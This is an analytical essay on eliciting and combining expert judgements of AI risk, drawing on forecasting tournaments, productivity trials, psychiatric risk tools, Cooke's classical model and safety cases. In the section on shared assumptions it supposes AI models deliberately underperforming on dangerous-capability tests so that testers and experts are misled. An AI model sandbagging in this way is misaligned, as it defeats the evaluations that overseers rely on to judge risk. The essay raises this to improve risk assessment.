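AI company employees can misjudge their own work despite their inside knowledge, as the inflated productivity figures in Anthropic's staff polls suggest. They also have salaries, shares and friendships at stake. People who think the work is intolerably dangerous are less likely to join a frontier company and more likely to leave, so the remaining staff may be calmer than the evidence warrants, even if they are all honest. Outside safety researchers have the opposite bias, because they often entered the field out of worry.

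Goldman's tests suggest trusting insiders more on facts they can observe, such as whether a model loses track of a large codebase, than on whether the overall risk is acceptable. This is hard to apply because outsiders usually receive both judgements as a single verdict.

### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field had attended.

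Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to form two clusters of beliefs. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought that future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that we can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Many respondents held a mixture of beliefs from both clusters. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% also thought that such risks were overstated.

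Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Similarly, 58% had at most heard the name of scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Even for the alignment problem, the general challenge of getting AI to pursue human values and interests, a third had at most heard the name.

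People who knew these concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry could come first. The relationship is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning methods, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

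One explanation for disagreement on this scale is that the field is immature. Eighteenth-century instrument makers disagreed by several degrees about the boiling point of water, yet they knew far more about heat than their customers did. On this view, some people probably know more about AI danger than others, and their disagreements should shrink as evidence comes in.

On the other reading, nobody is an expert on AI danger. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* takes roughly this view, and contrasts AI forecasters with the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do and the climatologists who predict how fast the Earth will warm. Goldman's definition partly supports this view, because it requires an expert to know a substantial body of truths, not just more than the public knows. On this reading, a survey of AI researchers about catastrophe mostly reflects their temperaments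 and what they have read.

If the field is merely immature, shared evidence should bring experts closer together, and people with better track records should lean towards one side. Neither should happen if nobody is an expert. In Field's own survey, respondents read a short passage about AI part-way through, and their views hardly changed, whichever passage they read. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and others have run much longer.

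### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts predict the answers to 172 questions about threats to humanity, and encouraged them to persuade each other. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises the tournament's report, the experts' median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. After months of structured debate, the two groups had barely converged.

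The gap may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted concern about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Such estimates are also sensitive to the format of the question. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, changing the format lowered the typical answer from about 5% to about 1 in 15 million.

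By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
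| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. A single surprise would be weak evidence, since outcomes with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as four independent ones would be, because all four resulted from the same general advance in language models.

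Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the recent trend. Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

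The correlations between accuracy on these short-run questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Track records therefore give little help in choosing between the 3% and 0.38% estimates of extinction risk. Together with the failure to converge, this suggests that nobody is yet an expert on extinction. However, only 38 questions had answers, and few were about AI, so a real relationship could have gone undetected.

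### Forecasts of biological risk

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments.

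Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts. By then, models could probably also give strong answers to long written questions about biological threats, a second ability on the list.

Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that the risk was already about 1.5%. But the institute surveyed a different panel some months later, for the study of the novice laboratory trial by Parry and colleagues, and the median forecast was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of disaster. Perhaps many of the second panel had not heard about the test result, or perhaps a score seems more alarming when it is hypothetical than after a model has achieved it and nothing has happened. The panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests caution about expert statements like "if a model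 could do this, I would be worried".

The second panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the trial's results came out, they predicted what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
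| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With 76 or 77 people in each group, chance could easily have moved the results by a few percentage points. The 95% interval is about 3% to 15% for the internet-only group and about 2% to 13% for the AI group. The panel's 12% was compatible with the result, but its 27% was not, and both of the virologists' figures were far too high. Even the superforecasters overestimated the AI group. The ranking of the three panels is less certain because they were small.

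The people who knew most about virology were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. Hong and colleagues gave the novices objectives but no protocols, and left them to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, a choice that may seem obvious to a virologist. The virologists also had little chance to learn from earlier trials. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that previous studies of how much AI helps people do harm, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had samples that were too small or lacked a proper control group. The experts might have been more accurate about on-screen tasks, where Zhang and colleagues found that AI helped novices far more.

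Parry and colleagues then showed the panel the results and each other's forecasts. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread of opinion narrowed considerably, whereas months of argument about extinction had produced no comparable convergence. One would expect this narrowing in an immature field with some real knowledge, though some people may simply have moved towards the group.

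The trial covered only novices. Nobody has run a similar trial on whether AI helps teams of experts design something new. That question might matter more, but METR expects such a trial to be harder to set up.

### METR's productivity trials

The clearest evidence that experience does not always correct a mistaken belief about AI comes from software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each of about two hours, and a virtual coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR, which ran the trial, measured the change in working time as

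S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so that a negative S means AI saved time.

The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, as 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

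These programmers had long practice in a regular environment, and their intuitions about how long each task would take were good, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they got no feedback on the effect of AI, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. A programmer who finished a task in two hours with AI never found out whether he would have finished sooner without it. People who use AI all day at a frontier company lack the same feedback.

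In the laboratory trial, novices who used AI became less impressed with it over the weeks, perhaps because a dead cell culture is harder to overlook than a few lost minutes. Novices without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. The group with AI did tend to get further through the tasks, so their growing disappointment doesn't necessarily mean their judgement became more accurate.

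The slowdown was measured in early 2025, and METR's later data suggest a speedup. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, though both intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the acceleration from recent models as material.

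As its trial method stopped working well, METR turned to cruder methods. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using a coding agent in January 2026, and estimated that they finished those tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. It treats this as a soft upper bound on their real gain, since people use AI most on the tasks where it helps most. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

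METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value in that survey. METR thinks this may be because they knew about the earlier trial and had learned to distrust their impressions, though it concedes that they might have overcorrected. If that explanation is right, it is encouraging, because these evaluators became better judges after someone measured how wrong people like them had been. METR also suggests that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the effect of AI, and rely less on the people doing the work.

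### Which way the errors run

Experts and forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Models passed difficult tests sooner than they expected, but the models of early and mid-2025 helped people with real work less than they expected. The biology experts made both mistakes within about a year. Models matched top virologists about five years sooner than they predicted, and those who forecast the results of the laboratory trial greatly overestimated how well beginners would do with AI.

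A uniform correction, such as doubling every expert's estimate of risk, would therefore make some judgements worse. The correction should depend on the kind of claim the expert is making. The record gives reason to suspect that when experts say no model will pass a test for years, one may pass sooner, and that when a model does pass, experts may be too quick to conclude that people can now do the real task.

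The two mistakes can partly cancel out. Someone who expected models to reach an ability in 2031, and expected beginners to benefit from it at once, might be roughly right about when beginners benefit, even though both assumptions were wrong. The second mistake may also be temporary. The machine-learning experts wrongly predicted that AI would save programmers 38% of their working time in early 2025. That would make a programmer about 1.6 times as fast, which no longer looks far-fetched in 2026. After seeing the result of the laboratory trial, its panel now expects only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeats it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The panel may have overcorrected, since forecasters have often underestimated the speed of AI progress.

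### Capabilities can be scored and catastrophe cannot

All of this evidence concerns capabilities and their immediate usefulness. No comparable record exists for judgements about catastrophe, and it is hard to see how one could. If humanity does not survive to 2100, nobody will be able to score the forecasts. If it does, the superforecasters' median will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the experts' median 97%. These probabilities differ by a factor of only about 1.03, so even 75 years of waiting would provide almost no evidence about which group had judged better.

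Forecasts of smaller disasters are a little easier to test. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a major man-made epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, ten years without one would favour the first expert by a factor of only about 1.13. One epidemic would favour the second by a factor of five, but it would have killed at least 100,000 people.

Researchers can score forecasts about the steps that could lead to harm, such as whether a model passes a test or whether beginners succeed with its help. If someone is repeatedly wrong about those steps, there is reason to doubt any of their conclusions that depend on them. Being right about the steps is much weaker support for such a conclusion, because the forecaster must also judge whether anyone will try to cause harm and whether safeguards will stop them. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher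 Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

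## How should expert judgements be collected and combined?

Psychiatrists had to judge whether people were dangerous long before anyone asked the same about AI. Unlike AI experts, they can eventually learn whether many of their patients became violent. Researchers have used records of these outcomes to compare ways of reaching a judgement.

### Predicting violence in psychiatry

The oldest method is unstructured clinical judgement, in which a clinician talks to the patient, reads the file and forms an opinion without a set procedure. Actuarial tools replace that opinion with a formula. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* likens them to insurers' methods because they rely on factors that have been associated with violence in the past, without explaining why.

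Critics objected that a formula can miss crucial facts about an individual, such as a threat against a named person. Psychologists therefore developed structured professional judgement, which *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm* describes as a third generation of risk assessment. The clinician rates a fixed list of risk factors but makes the final judgement personally. The leading version, the HCR-20, separates facts about the patient's past from factors that can change with time and treatment.

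Structure seems to make expert judgement more accurate. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 judgements of the risk of offending. The tools' total scores predicted offending significantly better. Research on this question is limited, given its practical importance. An earlier overview, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found only nine systematic reviews, which drew on 46 primary studies.

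Even the better methods are only moderately accurate. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) examined tools for people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. The main tools give a randomly chosen patient who later became violent a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 50 studies, 49 had a high risk of bias, so the 70% figure is uncertain.

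Accuracy of this kind is of limited use when the outcome is rare. According to a summary by Palo Alto University, 41% of the people whom tools classed as high-risk went on to commit violent offences, while 91% of low-risk classifications were correct. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* describes a review of 24,827 people, 24% of whom offended. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool flags 80% of future offenders and 35% of everyone else. In a group with that rate of offending, about 42% of the people it flags will offend. If only one person in a thousand will offend, the figure falls to about 0.2%, although the tool is just as good at telling future offenders from everyone else. A warning sign for a rare AI catastrophe would raise false alarms for the same reason.

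Supporters of actuarial tools and of structured professional judgement still disagree about whether the clinician should make the final decision. *“Don’t know” scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth* reports that the two approaches predict about equally well. Discretion may introduce bias, but hospitals tend to prefer it because individual details help them plan treatment. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes the criticism that clinicians combine the factors informally, so two clinicians could agree on every rating and still reach different conclusions.

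AI evaluators can't settle this dispute by choosing an actuarial tool, because nobody can fit a formula to catastrophes that have not happened. But they can still do what the two approaches have in common, which is to decide which factors matter before looking at a model and record a rating for each. If Anthropic had done this in its staff survey, all 16 people would have had to rate the weaknesses that only some of them mentioned.

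### The Delphi method

Experts on a panel influence each other. A junior researcher may keep quiet about a doubt once a famous professor has spoken. The Delphi method reduces this pressure by having each expert answer privately, see the other answers and reasons without names, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method's principles of repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction to Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer's 1963 work.

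The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk between two rounds of private estimates. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. Answers in this form would have avoided the main weakness of Anthropic's survey.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method with 272 experts, who assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued. The definition of "catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms.

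If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The experts may well have thought that the risks overlap, so one disaster would count under several headings. But it would be worth showing them this combined figure and asking whether they accept it.

Delphi can expose inconsistencies and bring out reasons, but it includes no test of whether the experts estimate well, so a panel can complete every round properly and still settle on a number that is badly wrong.

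### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that does include such a test. His "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, rising sea levels and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

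For each question, the expert gives three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest.

The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from these shares. With M seed questions, the analyst calculates

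D = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

where pₖ is the expected share in bin k and sₖ is the actual share. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two imaginary experts with ten seed questions each:

| | Below 5% estimate | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% estimate | D | Calibration score |
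|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

For expert A, D is 20 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)), and the empty bin adds zero. Half of the true values fell outside expert B's ranges, which should have held about nine in ten of them, so B was badly overconfident.

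An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be of any use, so Cooke added an information score. For each question it is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

where rₖ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that bin k takes up, and the analyst averages I over the questions. Suppose the quantity is a percentage. If A's three estimates are 30, 50 and 70, the four bins take up 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the range, and I is about 0.55. If B's estimates are 40, 50 and 60, I is about 1.15.

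Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If those ranges are typical of the two experts, A gets 0.68 × 0.55 ≈ 0.38 (96% of the total) and B gets 0.014 × 1.15 ≈ 0.016 (4%). B's narrower ranges make little difference because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Analysts often also exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off such as 0.05.

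The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' full probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges instead can go badly wrong. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gives an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the original ranges and which both experts consider very unlikely.

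### How well performance weights work

Cooke and colleagues tested the model on 49 studies with 516 experts. Only 133 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05, but most panels had at least one or two who did. They calculated the weights from about 80% of the seed questions and tested the combined judgement on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

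They also tested whether the best experts were merely lucky. For each panel, they shuffled the answers among its members 1,000 times, which should make little difference if nobody has any lasting skill. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce about two or three such studies, so some experts really are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

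Performance weights scored better overall than equal weights on the held-out questions because they produced narrower ranges, but their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. That trade-off may be a good one when planning for an invasive fish in Lake Erie, one of the subjects in the data. It is less attractive for catastrophic risk, where a range that wrongly excludes the worst outcomes could do great harm.

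The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight under at least one selection of seed questions, and seven of them had weights that swung between 0 and 1 depending on the selection. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) warns against reading much into small differences in score. With ten seeds, even the best possible result scores only 0.83, and the chi-square approximation is poor. In one example, an expert's score falls from 0.83 to 0.39 because four of the middle estimates happen to be exactly right, which moves those answers into a different bin. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds for studies of moderate size.

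Some specialists reject Cooke's model altogether, and equal weights often do about as well when people only want a best estimate. Cooke helped run the largest validation of his method, which used the same scores that determine the weights. But in some evidence that does not depend on those scores, the simple average of experts' middle estimates was typically about 1.6 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted combination's middle estimate.

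### Seed questions for AI danger

Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions about the same subject as the question of interest. Questions about a neighbouring subject are less desirable, especially if the answers already exist. Seed questions for experts on AI danger could easily cover benchmark scores or how much models help novices, but the question of interest is whether a model will contribute to a rare disaster. Nobody knows how well skill at answering such seed questions carries over to predicting rare disasters.

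There are reasons to doubt that experts' accuracy on testable questions predicts their accuracy about catastrophes. The tournament on existential risk found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. Hanea and Nane also cite two studies in which people who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires judging dependence, because the same factor might make an attack easier to attempt, more likely to succeed and harder to stop. Ten seed questions can show that an expert's 90% ranges are far too narrow, but they cannot distinguish someone who is right about one-in-a-thousand events from someone who is wrong about them by a factor of a hundred.

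Near-term forecasts are a partial remedy. A panel could predict the result of the next laboratory trial, how often outside testers will get past a new safeguard, or how many ransomware attacks companies will report next quarter. The virologists' forecasts of the novice trial would have counted against them, and after similar results on a dozen more questions, an analyst could reasonably give less weight to their views on what novices can do. The analyst should not give less weight to their views on how dangerous a particular virus is, since the trial did not test that. Different experts may therefore deserve to be heard on different parts of the same risk, so the risk has to be divided into those parts.

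### Breaking a risk into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of doing this in December 2025. They describe a specific scenario, estimate its risk without AI, and then ask experts how AI would change each part. In their main application, cyberattacks, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

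The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code, each conditional on completing the one before. Experts answer questions such as "If this is the hardest test task a model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with that model to complete this step?" Their answers connect test scores to harm, so analysts can update the estimate when a new model gets a higher score.

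The experts give a range as well as a best guess for each quantity. A computer draws one value for every quantity from a single expert's ranges and calculates the damage, then repeats this many times across the panel. Drawing from one expert at a time preserves any tendency for the same person to estimate high or low on everything.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. For one of these, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts to join a two-round panel, and nine agreed. The model had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI ability, so a full set required 50 estimates per person in each round. Fatigue may explain some odd answers. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently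 overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as people who take disagreement seriously might. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This suggests that the experts meant rather different things by a plausible range. It does not measure their accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

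For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Claude sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI model, which makes no sense because the more capable model could do everything the other could. The results indicated that current AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, though the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

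Dividing a risk into steps makes disagreements easier to find, and some steps can have their own seed questions. But it also introduces errors. Murray and colleagues point out that a detailed model will leave out some routes to harm that an expert might have allowed for in a single overall estimate. The experts may also imagine different attacks, and then their combined answers don't describe any particular one.

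Small errors in estimating each step of an attack compound if they are all in the same direction. If an attack has five steps and the panel gives each a 50% chance of success, the attack's overall chance of success is about 3%. If the true chance for every step is 60%, the overall chance is nearly 8%.

### Confidence in a safety case

The same arithmetic applies to safety cases. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a safety case for the claim that an AI model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. They took a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. They calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment would require 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

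Few expert judgements about AI deserve 99.3% confidence, and a complete safety case would contain many more components. If it had 100, each would need about 99.95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting the same claim with several different arguments could strengthen a case. If two arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is, but only if a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in the other more likely.

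Confidence in an argument is different from the probability it gives, and the difference can be very large for rare events. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, and experts are 95% confident in the reasoning. If the reasoning is wrong, they think the chance could be one in a thousand. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about one in 20,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken, so making its calculation more precise would barely change the result.

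Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but they thought trying to do so improved the safety case because it forced people to look for specific doubts. They recommend including people from outside the company in that search.

### Ranges and degrees of ignorance

An expert who says "10%" may have strong evidence for that figure or almost none. A range such as 1% to 30% gives the reader more information, and theories of imprecise probability let people reason with ranges without reducing them to a single number.

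In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends a related approach based on two quantities. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces you haven't seen, your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one face definitely has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might also have stars. You might give a single probability of 1/3, since one of the three faces you have seen has a star, but this would hide how much you don't know.

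Lohn would have experts divide their judgement of a catastrophe into evidence for it, evidence against it and ignorance. His example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe shows why the division matters. The combined result depends on what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on how the analyst handles contradictions:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
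|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part of the evidence and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as ignorance. Both rules treat the experts as independent sources. If the experts had read the same articles, logarithmic pooling would be more suitable, and it gives a result closer to an average.

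The wide spread of results is also a weakness, and Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes and that no rule is always best. Experts also have more practice with probabilities than with Belief, and it is not obvious how to score a statement of Belief against events. His simplest proposal, to keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, seems the most useful. The answers might show that two people whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

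### Assumptions that all the experts share

None of these methods can correct a mistaken assumption that the whole panel shares. Collecting answers privately stops experts from copying each other during the study, but they may have learned the same assumption years before. Simulating five experts with one language model doesn't solve this, because they are likely to share the model's blind spots. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' answers varied less than the human panel's.

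Cooke's seed questions can reveal a habit that experts share, such as giving ranges that are too narrow, but only if it affects their answers to those questions. If AI models deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, and the seed questions ask experts to predict scores on those tests, the experts who best predict the misleading scores will receive the most weight. Murray and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their own method, where all the risk estimates will be too low if testers have failed to draw out what AI models can do. They expect this possibility to matter more than any other quantity in their risk models.

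Once somebody has named an assumption, the panel can make one estimate for if it is true and another for if it is false. For example, experts might put the chance of a disaster at 0.3% if tests reveal models' full abilities and at 3% if they do not. If they see a 20% chance that the tests fall short, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.3% + 0.2 × 3%, or 0.84%, nearly three times the original 0.3%. This only works if someone thinks to question the tests, so it helps to include a few panelists who learned about AI in different places and have already disagreed with the others.

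## When is a weak judgement enough to act on?

A panel can follow every procedure for collecting judgements and still end up with a doubtful figure, such as a 0.84% chance of disaster. Whether a company should hold back a model because of that figure depends on how bad the disaster would be and what would be lost by holding it back. Few people would board an aircraft with a 0.84% chance of crashing, even though the same chance of rain is no reason to carry an umbrella.

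### The cost of each kind of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of being wrong. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

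Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. With AI, one error is to treat a safe model as dangerous, and the other is to treat a dangerous model as safe. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that when an overly strict evaluation leads to the first error, people lose a useful model and may also distrust the evaluation later, when the risk is real.

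Rudner argued that scientists who only report a probability, and let other people decide what to do about it, must still decide whether their evidence is good enough, because reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

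Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, seems to give a better answer, which is that scientists make many choices that affect the result before they have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven who did the 1990 review, at the paper industry's request, could not agree on how to classify some of the growths and decided by majority vote. Calling every doubtful growth harmless will raise few false alarms but may leave the public exposed to a poison, while calling every one a cancer will protect the public better but may impose needless costs on industry. Regulators see only the totals, so they cannot correct for how the pathologists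 classified doubtful growths.

Five answers in Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 pointed to a higher risk, and Anthropic faced a similar choice over them. Counting doubtful answers as "yes" would have made a false alarm more likely and a missed danger less likely.

Douglas does not think values can replace evidence. The costs of error can affect how much evidence we should demand for a claim, but not whether the claim is true, so the severity of a possible disaster does not make it more likely.

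### A rule for precautions

Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and prevents a share r of the expected harm. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + p(1 − r)L, which includes the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if the second figure is smaller, which means that

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

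For example, a company might delay a release to strengthen its safeguards. If the harm would be 500 times as bad as the delay and the safeguards would prevent half of it, the threshold probability of harm is 1 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.4%. The company could be 99% sure that no harm would occur and still have good reason to delay, because the remaining 1% is above the threshold.

| Probability of harm | Expected harm prevented | Worth a cost of 1? |
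|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25 | No |
| 0.4% | 1 | Break-even |
| 3% | 7.5 | Yes |
| 30% | 75 | Yes |

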